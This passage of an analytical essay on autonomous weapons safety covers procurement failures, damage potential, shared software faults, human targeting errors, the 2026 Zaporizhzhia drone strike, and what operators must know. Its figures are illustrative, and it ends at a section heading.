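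Ding (2024) argues in *Machine Failing* that both sides start their analysis too late. They study how armed forces run a system once they have it, but by then contractors and procurement officials have made most of the decisions that matter for safety. He cites a study of military aviation accidents that places 70 to 90 per cent of such decisions at the concept stage. The US military has usually bought software by the "waterfall" method, in which officials fix the requirements first, and design, programming and testing follow in order. Soldiers try the product near the end, when major changes cost too much, so they may have to accept any hazards they find.

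One of his cases is the American destroyer John S. McCain, which turned suddenly to port near the Strait of Malacca on 21 August 2017 and hit an oil tanker, killing ten sailors. About an hour earlier, the captain had switched the navigation system to its backup mode, which allowed several stations to take over the steering. The crew became confused about which station controlled which propeller, and their touch screens lacked the feel of a mechanical throttle.

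The crew were exhausted and had little training on the system, so bad management explains part of the collision. But the captain had become used to backup mode partly because he could not understand some of the automated functions. In effect he worked around a procedure that didn't suit the ship, as the carrier researchers admire crews for doing, but doing so removed safeguards. The navy had modernised the system without consulting its own specialists in how people use machines. When it surveyed crews after the collision, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

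Ding finds a similar history behind two other cases, the cruiser Vincennes's downing of an Iranian airliner in 1988 and the Patriot shoot-downs of 2003. In the 1970s, an engineer on the cruiser's combat system had argued unsuccessfully for a display showing how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Patriot had already had trouble telling friend from foe in exercises. Ding also points to Dhahran, where programmers had written a fix for the clock error before the Scud struck, so the failure was hardly an unforeseeable interaction.

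His contrasting case is the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, when the US Air Force planned flights for more than 120,000 people with a tool from Kessel Run, its own software unit. Kessel Run works in short cycles and asks users for feedback throughout. When the surge in flights overloaded the tool, the team fixed it within 12 hours with help from its users.

Ding chose accidents that other writers had treated as typical of the two older theories, which makes his test fairer. He also accepts that one of the Patriot shoot-downs fits Perrow's account quite well. His comparison is weak, though, because if most American military software was built with the waterfall method, so was most of the software that never caused an accident. Kabul is also only one success, and it involved a flight-scheduling tool. Still, his argument makes some "normal" accidents look avoidable, because people knew about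 the fault and had years to act.

None of these explanations depends on autonomy, since complex interactions, careless crews and bad procurement also cause accidents with weapons that people aim and fire themselves. In most of these accidents, though, a crew was present and could at least try to deal with the machine's faults.

### How much harm before someone regains control

Scharre assumes that some faults will get through whatever anyone does. He then asks how much a faulty weapon can attack before a person regains control, and calls this its damage potential. It depends on how destructive each attack is, how far the weapon can travel, how much ammunition it carries, how fast it attacks and how long people take to stop it. The last three set a ceiling on the number of wrong attacks. Scharre makes the argument in words, but it can be written as a formula:

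N = the smaller of A and r × t

Here N is the largest possible number of wrong attacks, A is the number of attacks the ammunition allows, r is the rate of attack, and t is the time people need to notice the fault and stop the weapon. Some invented weapons show how it works:

| Weapon | A | r | t | r × t | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone with a supervisor watching by video link | 8 | One every 2 minutes | 6 minutes | 3 | 3 |
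| The same drone with no link, back at base after 6 hours | 8 | One every 2 minutes | 360 minutes | 180 | 8 |
| Ship's gun with a supervisor beside it | 25 | One every 3 seconds | 12 seconds | 4 | 4 |
| Loitering munition with no link | 1 | Single use | Whole flight | Does not apply | 1 |

If an operator has to approve each attack, the drone waits after every shot. The operator may approve one wrong target and then notice the mistake, so N, the number of wrong attacks, falls to one. But an operator who trusts the machine too much could keep approving wrong targets, and the approval requirement would then do little to prevent further wrong attacks.

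The supervisor of the ship's gun can stop it, but only after four wrong attacks, because the gun works faster than a person can react. Scharre compares this to giving the passenger in a self-driving car a steering wheel at motorway speed. The time t also includes working out that something is wrong, which can take far longer than pressing a button. On Apollo 13, the astronauts and ground controllers took 17 minutes to trace strange instrument readings to an exploded oxygen tank, even though the crew had heard the bang.

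A malfunctioning weapon is usually easier to make safe than a malfunctioning spacecraft or reactor. The operators at Three Mile Island had to keep the reactor cool, so they needed to understand what was wrong during the accident, whereas a gun crew can usually switch off the gun and investigate afterwards. But if a ship is under missile attack, switching off its gun may let a missile sink it. Supervisors therefore have the strongest reason to keep the weapon running when it is firing fastest.

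The formula leaves out the chance that the weapon will encounter a wrong target, which depends on how far and how long it searches. Scharre compares two weapons that destroy radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes toward a radar whose position the crew roughly know. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, can search for more than two and a half hours. Each can hit only one object, so N is one for both. Suppose there is on average one civilian radar resembling the target in every 500 square kilometres, and that the HARM's sensor covers 25 square kilometres while the Harpy searches 1,000. The HARM would then have about a 5 per cent chance of encountering such a radar and the Harpy about an 86 per cent chance, so the same recognition fault is much more dangerous in the Harpy.

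The formula applies whether or not a computer controls the weapon. The crew at Lohatla had set their gun to manual, and it still fired too fast for anyone to stop it in time. Scharre calls the risk of autonomous weapons "qualitatively different" from that of weapons whose operators approve each target, which seems too strong for a single weapon. Removing the link raised the most wrong attacks the invented drone could make from three to eight, which is serious but is the same danger on a larger scale. The argument for a different kind of risk is stronger when many weapons share the same software.

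### One fault in a hundred weapons

Suppose an army launches 100 munitions. In one version of the story, each has its own 1 per cent chance of a fault that makes it attack the wrong target, and a fault in one tells you nothing about the others. A loose wire might behave like this. In the other version, there is a 1 per cent chance that all 100 have the same fault and a 99 per cent chance that none has it. A flaw in shared software is closer to this, and engineers call the result a common-cause failure. On average, one munition fails in either version, since 100 × 0.01 = 1 and 0.01 × 100 = 1. The risks are otherwise nothing alike:

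| Outcome | Independent faults | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| No failures | 37 per cent | 99 per cent |
| At least 5 failures | 0.3 per cent | 1 per cent |
| At least 10 failures | About 1 in 13 million | 1 per cent |
| All 100 fail | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 1 per cent |

An average failure rate of 1 per cent can result from independent faults or from a fault that all the weapons share. The army will probably see a failure or two from independent faults and can plan for them, but with a shared fault it will almost certainly see nothing wrong, possibly for years, and then lose control of all the weapons at once.

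Real weapons have both independent and shared faults. Suppose nine-tenths of the risk comes from loose wires and one-tenth from software, so that each of 100 munitions has a 0.9 per cent chance of its own fault and there is a 0.1 per cent chance that a software fault affects them all. The average is still about one failure, but the chance of ten or more is about one in a thousand, some 13,000 times higher than if all faults were independent. Even a small risk of a shared fault therefore accounts for nearly all the danger of a mass failure.

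Repeated testing can easily miss a software flaw that appears only under particular conditions. Firing 1,000 munitions on a range gives a fair estimate of how often wires come loose, but it may reveal nothing about such a flaw if those conditions never occur on the range. Scharre gives the example of eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific, whose onboard computers all shut down when they crossed the international date line. Testers had not discovered what crossing the line would do to the software, and no number of flights on one side of it would have shown them.

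Weapons that share a flaw do not always fail together. The Patriot's clock error, for example, disabled only the batteries that had run for many hours. A hundred munitions sent to the same valley on the same morning are more likely to fail together than munitions spread over several fronts, because they will meet much the same conditions. But one update can correct a shared flaw everywhere, as it eventually did for the Patriot.

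Scharre contrasts this with people, who make different mistakes in the same situation, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to misjudge the same thing in the same way. That is broadly right, but soldiers share maps, orders and radio reports, and a false report can mislead many of them at once. At Nasiriyah in Iraq, on 23 March 2003, the pilots of American A-10 attack aircraft were told that no friendly troops were north of a bridge, but a company of US Marines was already there. The aircraft made at least eight attacks in about 20 minutes, and at least ten Marines died.

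### Human error and the wider safety net

The attack at Nasiriyah is one of the cases in a 2018 report by Larry Lewis for CNA, an American research organisation that analyses military operations. Lewis used the record of recent wars to show how often people make mistakes in the final decision to fire, which many diplomats and campaigners want to reserve for a person. According to CNA (2018), misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. In major combat in Iraq in 2003, 19 of 109 American casualties, or 17 per cent, came from fratricide, meaning attacks by their own side.

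In Kunar province in May 2011, soldiers who had been attacked every day for a week saw four figures who seemed to be digging on a ridge, one with what looked like a weapon on its back. The soldiers fired on what turned out to be girls cutting grass with sickles, and one girl died.

People can attack civilians by mistake even when they have plenty of time to look. In February 2010, an American drone crew watched a convoy in Uruzgan province for about three and a half hours. Analysts elsewhere told the crew that there were children in it, but the crew did not pass this on to the troops who had to decide whether to attack. Helicopters then attacked the vehicles, causing 23 civilian casualties.

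CNA also reports that drone strikes in Afghanistan, all of them under human control, produced incidents with civilian casualties at ten times the rate of strikes by crewed aircraft. The drones had excellent cameras and precise weapons. But the chain of command was complicated, people in it did not share what they knew, and the drones' reputation for precision encouraged units to take less care. The finding applies to one period of one war, but it is a good reason to judge a weapon together with the people and procedures around it.

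Lewis therefore wants safeguards at every stage of targeting. From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan worked harder to learn what normal daily life looked like in an area. Its planners also placed snipers in advance so that troops would need artillery or bombs less. Soldiers then made fewer rushed decisions, and civilian casualties fell with no apparent loss of military effectiveness. An army could prepare in the same way for using an autonomous weapon, and start with settings such as the deep sea, where civilians are rare. Lewis adds that if autonomous weapons turned out to hit the wrong target less often than other weapons, the legal duty of precaution might favour using them.

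This is a strong argument against treating human control as a guarantee of safety, but a weaker one for removing that control, because casualty records include the attacks that people failed to stop and mostly omit the ones they prevented. Scharre describes an attack that was prevented. Over Serbia in April 1999, an American airman was using a bomb's camera to steer it toward a suspected radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and the outline looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, he steered the bomb into an empty field. Nobody died, so counts of civilian casualties would not include the episode.

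People cut short several of the attacks that CNA describes. The helicopter pilots in Uruzgan stopped when they saw people in brightly coloured clothes running from the vehicles. Near Basra, American pilots attacked British armoured vehicles that they had mistaken for Iraqi ones. They stopped after red smoke and a radio message alerted them to the mistake, but one British soldier had already died. In both cases, the pilots had failed to prevent a mistaken attack, but they could still stop it once they recognised the mistake or someone told them.

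Lewis (2018), in *AI and Autonomy in War*, says the risks of autonomy include fewer chances to communicate and the lack of an operator to override the system. He notes that confusion is common in military operations and often does no harm, because people sort it out over the radio. A weapon that is out of contact may not get that correction. Lewis and Scharre agree on this risk, but Lewis thinks armed forces can manage it through testing, training and planning, whereas Scharre would keep a person able to intervene wherever possible.

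Lewis writes mostly about how often attacks go wrong, and Scharre about how far each failure goes before someone stops it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that human crews make a mistake on 2 missions in 100 and hit one wrong target each time. That is two wrong attacks per 100 missions. If an autonomous drone makes a mistake on only 1 mission in 200 but fires all eight of its missiles at wrong targets when it does, that is four wrong attacks per 100 missions. The drone is a quarter as likely to make a mistake but does twice the harm. Real numbers would require a reliable count of autonomous strikes, which does not yet exist.

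### The drone strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian drones flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Their operators had launched them toward a petrol station and had no radio link to them afterwards, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, which draws on a New York Times investigation. One drone missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), these were the first civilian deaths Ukraine had documented from a Russian drone of this kind.

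The evidence that software picked the target is good but incomplete. Investigators found no antennas for contact with an operator, but a drone without antennas could also follow a programmed route, as the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes. The better evidence comes from small Nvidia computers inside the drones. They were unencrypted, so specialists could read the terrain images used for navigation and the code for recognising targets. The targets included propane tanks.

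The two accounts differ on where the computers came from. Hindustan Times says the evidence came from the drone that struck, but Rzeczpospolita says the two drones that reporters saw had failed to explode in earlier attacks. If investigators had only the computers from those two drones, they partly inferred how the fatal drone worked from others like it. Most of the people who examined the wreckage were Ukrainian, so they were not neutral. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said this would be the first documented case of its kind if the findings hold.

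If their account is right, the accident that caused the deaths had two parts, which should be considered separately. The first is that the drone missed the propane tanks it was aimed at and hit a wall. A human pilot could also have missed, especially with a poor picture or a jammed signal. Nothing published shows that the software mistook the apartment building for a target. Autonomy also did not lead to repeated attacks, because the drone could explode only once.

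Second, nobody could call the drone off. Both armies already use drones that steer themselves for the last stretch, after a pilot has marked the target. In tests in September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry required drones to lock on from at least 500 metres away. At an assumed speed of 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers that distance in 18 seconds. At the same speed, it would take more than eight minutes to fly the 14 kilometres from the front to the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. People can walk into a street or take shelter beside a wall in that time, and the operators had no way to see them or respond.

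A link might not have saved the three people. The operators had sent explosives to a petrol station with an apartment building close by, and people willing to do that may not have called off the strike on seeing someone near it. A perfect hit on the propane tanks could also have killed people. This favours Lewis's view, because a person made the decision that most endangered the residents, and made it before launch. Scharre's argument explains what the operators lacked after launch, a chance to prevent the deaths, but nobody can say how good that chance would have been.

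If all six drones had the same software and it had mistaken some common object for a propane tank, all six could have attacked the wrong thing, and nobody could have stopped the later ones after seeing the first one's mistake. No report suggests that this happened.

The drones had no link because both sides jam radio signals so heavily that many piloted drones never reach their targets. Jamming can also make a piloted drone impossible to recall. One alternative is a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable, which the enemy cannot jam and which lets the pilot break off the attack. Russia already uses these in large numbers, so operators do not always have to choose between full autonomy and a useless drone, though the cable keeps the drone tethered to its launch point.

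### Limits that work without a link

If nobody can call a weapon off after launch, people have to limit the harm beforehand. In a 2017 statement that CNA quotes, the ICRC proposed restricting a weapon's tasks, target types, surroundings, operating time and range of movement. Each restriction affects a different part of Scharre's argument.

The simplest safeguard is a cap on the number of attacks. The hypothetical autonomous drone with eight missiles made a mistake on 1 mission in 200 and caused four wrong attacks per 100 missions. If it must return to base after two attacks, the figure falls to one, which is better than the human crews managed. The cap works even if nobody ever identifies the fault. American regulators introduced a similar safeguard for stock exchanges after the crash of 2010. Automatic "circuit breakers" now halt trading when prices fall too fast, and on one day in August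 2015 they tripped more than 1,000 times. The military disadvantage of a cap is that a drone that has found a column of enemy tanks must also leave after two attacks.

Limits on time and area both reduce the number of wrong targets the weapon may encounter, and a time limit also keeps the commander's information current. Restricting the targets to objects such as warships or incoming missiles avoids the hardest judgements about people, although friendly aircraft may still be at risk.

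Armed forces also have to decide what a supervised weapon should do if it loses contact. Scharre sets out three options. A "fail-safe" weapon can attack only targets that a person has already approved, a "fail-dangerous" weapon can also defend itself, and a "fail-deadly" weapon can go on finding and attacking new targets. The fail-safe option is safest for bystanders, but it lets an enemy with a jammer stop the weapon from attacking anything new. If the enemy jams a fail-deadly weapon, it can keep attacking new targets without human supervision.

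A limit is only useful if it keeps working when the weapon fails. Suppose a drone uses satellite navigation both to find its search area and to detect when it has left. If the enemy feeds it a false position, it will search the wrong place without detecting that it has left its area. A timer that cuts the power after 20 minutes would still work, because it does not depend on the position. The drone could hurt someone when it falls, but it would stop searching for targets.

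Mines have been subject to legal limits like these for decades. Amended Protocol II, a 1996 agreement under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, limits failure rates for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. The mines must be designed so that no more than 10 per cent of those activated fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each must also have a backup that deactivates it, for example when its battery runs down, and the two features together must leave no more than one mine in 1,000 working after 120 days. If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 could remain after 30 days and up to ten could still work after 120 days. For other scattered mines, such as anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires similar features only as far as feasible and gives no percentages. States that have joined the separate treaty banning anti-personnel mines may not use them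 at all.

The figure of one in 1,000 comes from multiplying a 10 per cent failure rate for self-destruction by a 1 per cent failure rate for the backup. This is valid only if the two features fail for different reasons. The M85 bomblet's backup often failed along with its main fuze because both needed the same slide. A battery that runs down is a better backup because it needs no moving part or signal. The mine still contains its explosive after the battery runs down, so whoever clears the field has to treat it as live.

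## What an operator needs to know about the weapon

Limits on time, area and targets protect people only if whoever sets them knows which mistakes the weapon could make. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) point out that this knowledge may be missing when nobody can follow how a system gets from its inputs to its output. A commander who doesn't know that a drone confuses tractors with tanks has no reason to keep it away from farms. They conclude that nobody should deploy a system without a minimum understanding of it, and that someone who understands it only a little should set tight limits.

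### From the target profile to the stop command

The operator has to know what the weapon treats as a target, including things that nobody wants it to hit. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British group that campaigns for limits on weapons, suggests a test in *Predictability & understanding technology* (2021), by Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi. Users should be able to explain which outside conditions will make the weapon use force, even if they don't understand every line of code. For a radar-hunting munition, the answer might be any transmitter with a certain frequency and pulse pattern, so the operator can find out who else nearby has one.

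The operator also needs to know the conditions in which the developers tested the weapon. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) lists questions to ask about a system that uses AI, such as how accurate it is for each kind of object, whether the place of use resembles the test data, and whether it gets gradually worse or fails abruptly just outside the conditions it was designed for. The operator needs answers specific enough to check against the day's weather and terrain. For example, "tested down to −10 °C, never on snow" is more useful than "tested in winter".

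Larwood and colleagues also ask whether the system's mistakes follow a pattern, and whether a small change in its input can change its output a lot. An operator may be able to see this sensitivity, for example when a label flickers between "tank" and "truck" while the vehicle barely moves. The operator also needs a list of faults that show no warning sign, because a good decoy can produce a steady label with a high score. Warnings should also include numbers, unlike the one that Patriot crews received about "very long run times".

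Settings often change more than their names suggest. If the operator lowers the score at which a munition accepts a match, the munition will find more enemy radars but also dive on more civilian ones. The mode matters most, because it determines which tasks the weapon carries out by itself. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a UNIDIR study, describes research on cars that found a danger zone between partial and high automation, where drivers crashed because they thought the car was handling more than it was.

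The operator has to know whether the weapon will keep attacking new targets if it loses its radio link. The operator also has to know how it behaves if it loses one sensor, which is easier to overlook. Suppose a munition normally checks each radar match with its camera. If the lens fogs up and the software relies on radar alone, the fault has in effect widened the target profile.

To intervene, a supervisor needs awareness of the situation, enough time and a working means of control, according to the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019). Testers can measure the time beforehand. Suppose a munition dives for 12 seconds, and the operator needs four seconds to notice, five to judge the target and two to get a command through. That leaves one second, so an operator who looks away for two seconds at the wrong moment cannot stop the attack.

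"Stop" can also mean several things. One command may cancel the current dive and leave the munition searching for another target, while another may send it home or disarm it. The operator has to know what each command does, how the weapon confirms it, and when in the dive it becomes too late for any command to work.

### Who needs to know what

Wood and Rebera note that a senior commander may decide to deploy an opaque system with only a general grasp of it, whereas a unit's leaders can consider which of their people know it best. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes that a commander sign an "advance control directive", prepared beforehand, covering the circumstances in which an autonomous weapon may be used. The commander who signs it needs intimate knowledge of the weapon, while more senior leaders need a summary of the main decision points.

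Armies can easily overlook what maintainers need to know. At Lohatla, the maintainers had no reason to look for sheared pins, because the manufacturer had not told South Africa about the earlier failure abroad.

| Subject | Operator | Commander | Maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target profile | Which objects nearby fit it | Which civilian objects could fit it | Which version is on the weapon |
| Tested conditions | Whether today's conditions fall within them | Where and when to allow its use | Whether this weapon's sensors are as good as those in the tests |
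| Failures | Warning signs, and failures that have none | How likely they are and whom they could hurt | Wear, fault codes and failures in other units |
| Settings | What each one changes | Which ones to permit | Whether an update has altered them |
| Lost link or sensor | What the weapon will do next | Whether that is acceptable in this area | Whether it really does so |
| Time to intervene | Seconds available | Whether supervision is a real safeguard | Actual delay in the link |
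| Stopping | Each command and its confirmation | Who may order a stop | Whether the command works, and how to make the weapon safe afterwards |

The people who test a weapon have to pass this information on to the people who use it. In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a retired legal officer of the Royal Air Force, says that commanders may assume the weapons their state issues are lawful, within the limits in the documents that come with them. If testers find a problem and nobody writes it into those documents, the commander will probably never hear of it.

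### Mental models and well-placed trust

During an attack, operators rely on a mental model of how the weapon behaves and when it is likely to be wrong, rather than consulting a table. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (2013) notes that this model is always incomplete for a complex system, because the system can behave in more ways than anyone could learn. Training therefore has to concentrate on the gaps in the model that could get someone killed.

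*Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019) explains that a mental model can be functional, covering what a machine does, or structural, covering how it works. An operator who knows that a munition ignores any radar that switches off within ten seconds has functional knowledge. If the operator also has the structural knowledge that the software needs ten seconds of signal to recognise the pulse pattern, they can guess that the munition will miss a radar that changes its pattern every five seconds.

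*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) reports that people predicted complex algorithms very well if these were "available, compact, and aligned". Roughly, this means that people already know the concept, can think of it as one idea, and apply it as the algorithm does. "A radar that is transmitting" probably meets these conditions, but "a military-looking vehicle" may not, because a classifier can count different vehicles as military-looking than a soldier would. None of the algorithms was a weapon, but the result suggests that a familiar target category matters more than short code for predicting what a weapon will do.

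An operator's trust should match what the system can do, which Puscas calls calibration. Operators can trust a system too much or too little, and trust that matches its average performance can still be wrong in every setting. Suppose a munition identifies its target correctly on 95 per cent of missions at sea and 60 per cent in harbours, and flies six missions at sea for each one in a harbour. Its average is 90 per cent. An operator who expects 90 per cent accuracy everywhere will trust it slightly too little at sea and far too much in harbours, where most of the civilians are.

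### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose an air-defence system follows tracks, each the radar's record of one moving object, and one track in 1,000 is hostile. The system flags 99 per cent of the hostile tracks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. When it raises an alarm, the chance that the track is hostile is about 9 per cent, though many people would say 99 per cent.

It is easiest to see with 100,000 tracks. Of these, 100 are hostile and the system flags 99 of them. The other 99,900 are harmless, and it flags 1 per cent of those, which is 999. That makes 1,098 alarms, of which 99 are real. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the same result:

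P(hostile, given an alarm) = (0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09

Recall is the share of hostile tracks that the system flags, here 99 per cent, and precision is the share of its alarms that are right, here 9 per cent. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise the recall and leave out the precision. Overall accuracy is even less helpful, because this system labels 99 per cent of all tracks correctly, while one that never raised an alarm would label 99.9 per cent correctly.

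The alarms are still useful. An alarm raises the chance that a track is hostile from one in 1,000 to about one in 11, which is a good reason to look harder. A track that the system does not flag has only about one chance in 99,000 of being hostile. The operator can therefore rely on this system much more when it does not raise an alarm than when it does.

As with the drone in the farming valley, the share of alarms that are real depends on what else is there:

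| Hostile share of tracks | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99 per cent |
| 1 in 10 | 92 per cent |
| 1 in 100 | 50 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 per cent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 per cent |

The share of alarms that are real also depends on the kind of harmless traffic nearby. The false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is an average. It might come from tests in which 80 per cent of the harmless tracks were airliners, wrongly flagged 0.25 per cent of the time, and 20 per cent were light aircraft, wrongly flagged 4 per cent of the time. With one hostile track in 1,000, about 28 per cent of alarms would be real under an airline route, but only about 2 per cent beside a flying club. An operator therefore needs to know what flies in the area as well as how the system performed in tests.

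A second source of evidence can help a lot. Suppose a camera confirms 90 per cent of hostile tracks and wrongly confirms 2 per cent of harmless ones. If it confirms a radar alarm that had a 9 per cent chance of being real, the chance rises to about 82 per cent. This calculation holds only if the camera and the radar make their mistakes independently. If both misidentify a certain light aircraft as hostile, the camera's confirmation adds almost no evidence.

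With a supervised weapon, a person can look for this second piece of evidence after the alarm. An autonomous weapon that is out of contact attacks whatever it flags, so the commander has to do the calculation before launch. At a precision of 9 per cent, ten of every 11 attacks would hit the wrong thing.

### Does anyone need to know how it works inside?

Soldiers can use a rifle well without knowing any metallurgy. In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) thinks much the same applies to autonomous weapons. Many existing ones contain no AI, and he argues that users of these can act responsibly if they know when the weapon will work and when it will not, even if they can't design or repair it.

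Wood extends the argument by comparing opaque AI to a combat dog. A handler cannot see into a dog's mind but learns when it will behave and when it may not. Wood says he can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his own dog and respond to each, although a stranger with a written description would probably struggle. An animal psychologist might explain dogs in general better than he can and still be worse at predicting this one. Wood wants opaque weapons to have dedicated handlers who train with them. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) makes a similar argument, substituting "functional confidence" in the machine for the mutual understanding that commanders and subordinates normally need.

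One objection is that autonomous systems go where nobody knows what they will meet. *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a UNIDIR report (Holland Michel, 2020), gives the example of a drone mapping a network of tunnels. Even if the drone is very reliable, its operators cannot predict exactly what it will do, because they do not know what is in the tunnels. Wood replies that this is also true of a soldier sent into the tunnels. He thinks users need to predict how the drone will respond to a given thing, even if they cannot predict whether it will meet that thing.

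That reply works if users know which things make a difference, but Boothby worries that they may not. An opaque system might reach the right answers in tests for the wrong reasons, like the classifier that relied on sandy ground, and later apply the same reasoning with disastrous results. People make mistakes too, but Boothby thinks others can usually work out what went wrong and learn from it, which may be impossible with AI. He expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and to demand more of it where a mistake would do more harm, and he does not conclude that every unexplained system is unacceptable.

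According to Minor and colleagues, if developers train a weapon on pictures of tanks and cannot tell which features it responds to, the user can say only that it attacks things its software classifies as tanks. Moyes thinks this may be an unacceptable basis for a target profile, because the user cannot tell from it what will set the weapon off by mistake.

The comparison with dogs works well for a vehicle that a crew keeps for years, but less well for a munition that flies once. Shared software partly makes up for this, since experience with one munition applies to the next, which is not true of dogs. But an update can change every munition overnight. Wood and Rebera observe that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, before anyone has fully reviewed the previous version. A handler might then rely on habits the weapon no longer has.

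The comparison with rifles also leaves out the gunmaker. The soldier does not know why a barrel overheats, but the gunmaker does, and can warn that a new kind of cartridge will make it worse. Soldiers' knowledge of what a rifle does therefore depends on the gunmaker's knowledge of how it works. With a learned classifier, there may be nobody who knows how it works.

So Wood is probably right that operators can manage without knowing how the weapon works inside, but someone has to know where the test results stop applying. If nobody does, the safest course is to use the weapon only in conditions very close to those in the tests. The Army War College's *From Reliability to Fit* considers tested reliability good enough for software that identifies enemy vehicles, because operators can in principle check its answers and have it retrained. But an operator cannot check a munition that is out of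 contact until it has struck.

### Explanations and displays

Developers have tried to solve the problem with explainable AI, which gives reasons for its output. Wood doubts that this helps much in combat. A weapon may have no human supervisor to read the reasons, or one who has only seconds to do so. The reasons can also mislead. Wood describes a program that highlighted the parts of a dog photograph that counted as evidence for "Siberian husky", and then the parts that counted as evidence for "transverse flute". The two pictures looked remarkably similar. An operator who saw only the first would have thought the program was using the right parts of the photograph.

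Experiments provide modest support at best for explaining a system to the people who use it. *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots* (2020) reports that explanations only marginally improved operators' mental models of autonomous vehicles in the offshore industry, though the amount and form of the explanation made a significant difference. Puscas cites an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), in which people estimated apartment prices with a computer model's help. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at.

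*Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems* describes a study in which telling people why a system had done something increased both their understanding and their trust, while telling them why it had not done something else increased only their understanding. The second type of explanation seems safer for operators who already trust a weapon too much. An explanation such as "No attack on the northern radar, because its pulses are too short" also teaches them the limits of the target profile.

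Displays can teach operators about a weapon even without explanations. According to Puscas, a good display shows the weapon's current state, helps operators predict its behaviour, and lets them influence it. Designers do not always know which information operators want. In one set of studies, reconnaissance drone operators cared about pointing the camera and had little interest in steering the aircraft, so the designers removed direct control of its roll, pitch and yaw. That made the job easier, but some engineers warn that a simpler screen can hide a system's complexity without reducing it.

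Puscas gives the example of a display that shows an 87 per cent probability that something is a legitimate target. The operator has to judge whether that is high enough to attack, without knowing what the other 13 per cent consists of. The figure may also assume a different mix of traffic from the one outside. Puscas reports studies in which people performed better, and took over control better, when the display showed how uncertain the system was, so the main problem with "87 per cent" is that it gives the operator nothing to check. A more useful message might be "Signal fits. Two civilian transmitters in this area also fit. Not tested in heavy rain."

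Operators cannot count on having the display throughout an operation. *Meaningful Human Command* points out that a constant link gives the enemy more ways to attack the system. Jamming can also blank the screen when the operator most needs it. Operators therefore have to memorize the essential facts, or have them on paper, before launch.

### A briefing card for an invented munition

The Lapwing is an imaginary loitering munition that searches a coast for one type of air-defence radar. It needs no approval to attack, but an operator can cancel the attack while the radio link works. All the figures are invented.

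| Subject | Lapwing, software version 4.2 |
|---|---|
| Target | Any transmitter at 2.9 to 3.1 gigahertz with pulse pattern C |
| Civilian objects that fit | The old traffic radar in the harbour |
| Tested | Open sea and flat coast, −5 to 35 °C, up to 300 transmitters in range. Never tested in snow or over a city |
| Results | Found 96 per cent of target radars. Wrongly matched 0.5 per cent of other transmitters |
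| Today's traffic | About 3 target radars and 200 other transmitters. From 16:00 the fishing fleet is back, making 600 others |
| Warning signs | A match that comes and goes, or a position that jumps more than 100 metres |
| Failures without warning | Decoys that copy pattern C. False satellite signals that shift the position slowly |
| Settings | Match score 90: lower finds more radars and hits more wrong ones. Flight time: 40 minutes at most |
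| Lost radio link | Finishes any dive it has begun, accepts no new target, flies out to sea and disarms |
| Lost satellite signal | Drifts up to 50 metres a minute. Turns out to sea after four minutes |
| Time to intervene | 25 seconds from match to impact. A command takes 2 seconds to arrive, and none works in the last 5. That leaves 18 |
| Stopping | CANCEL ends the dive, and the search continues. ABORT ends the flight. If no SAFE message appears within 5 seconds, treat the munition as armed |

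The commander can estimate from these figures that enough munitions to cover the whole area should correctly match about 2.9 target radars (3 × 0.96) and wrongly match one other transmitter (200 × 0.005), so about a quarter of the matches will be wrong. That is too many to leave unsupervised, and the operator will need the 18 seconds to compare each match with a chart of known transmitters. Once the fishing fleet is back, about half the matches would be wrong, and the share may be higher because nobody has tested the Lapwing with more than 300 transmitters. The last launch therefore has to be no later than 15:20.

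A Lapwing that finds the harbour's traffic radar will almost certainly attack it, because the radar fits the profile, so the average does not apply to it. The commander has to draw the search area so that the munition cannot detect that radar, and add a margin of at least 200 metres in case the munition loses its satellite signal and drifts for four minutes. A false signal that shifts slowly could carry it farther without warning, so the operator should also compare its reported position with the view from its camera. If the maintainer installs version 4.3 that morning, the test results on the card may no longer hold, and the launch should wait for a new card.

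## How operators lose track of what the weapon is doing

An operator who has studied a good briefing card can still lose track of what the weapon is doing once it is running. Air-defence crews have done so repeatedly, and have shot down friendly aircraft and several airliners. Some inquiries into these incidents are detailed enough to distinguish the machine's errors from what the crew did not know.

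### A Tornado on its way home

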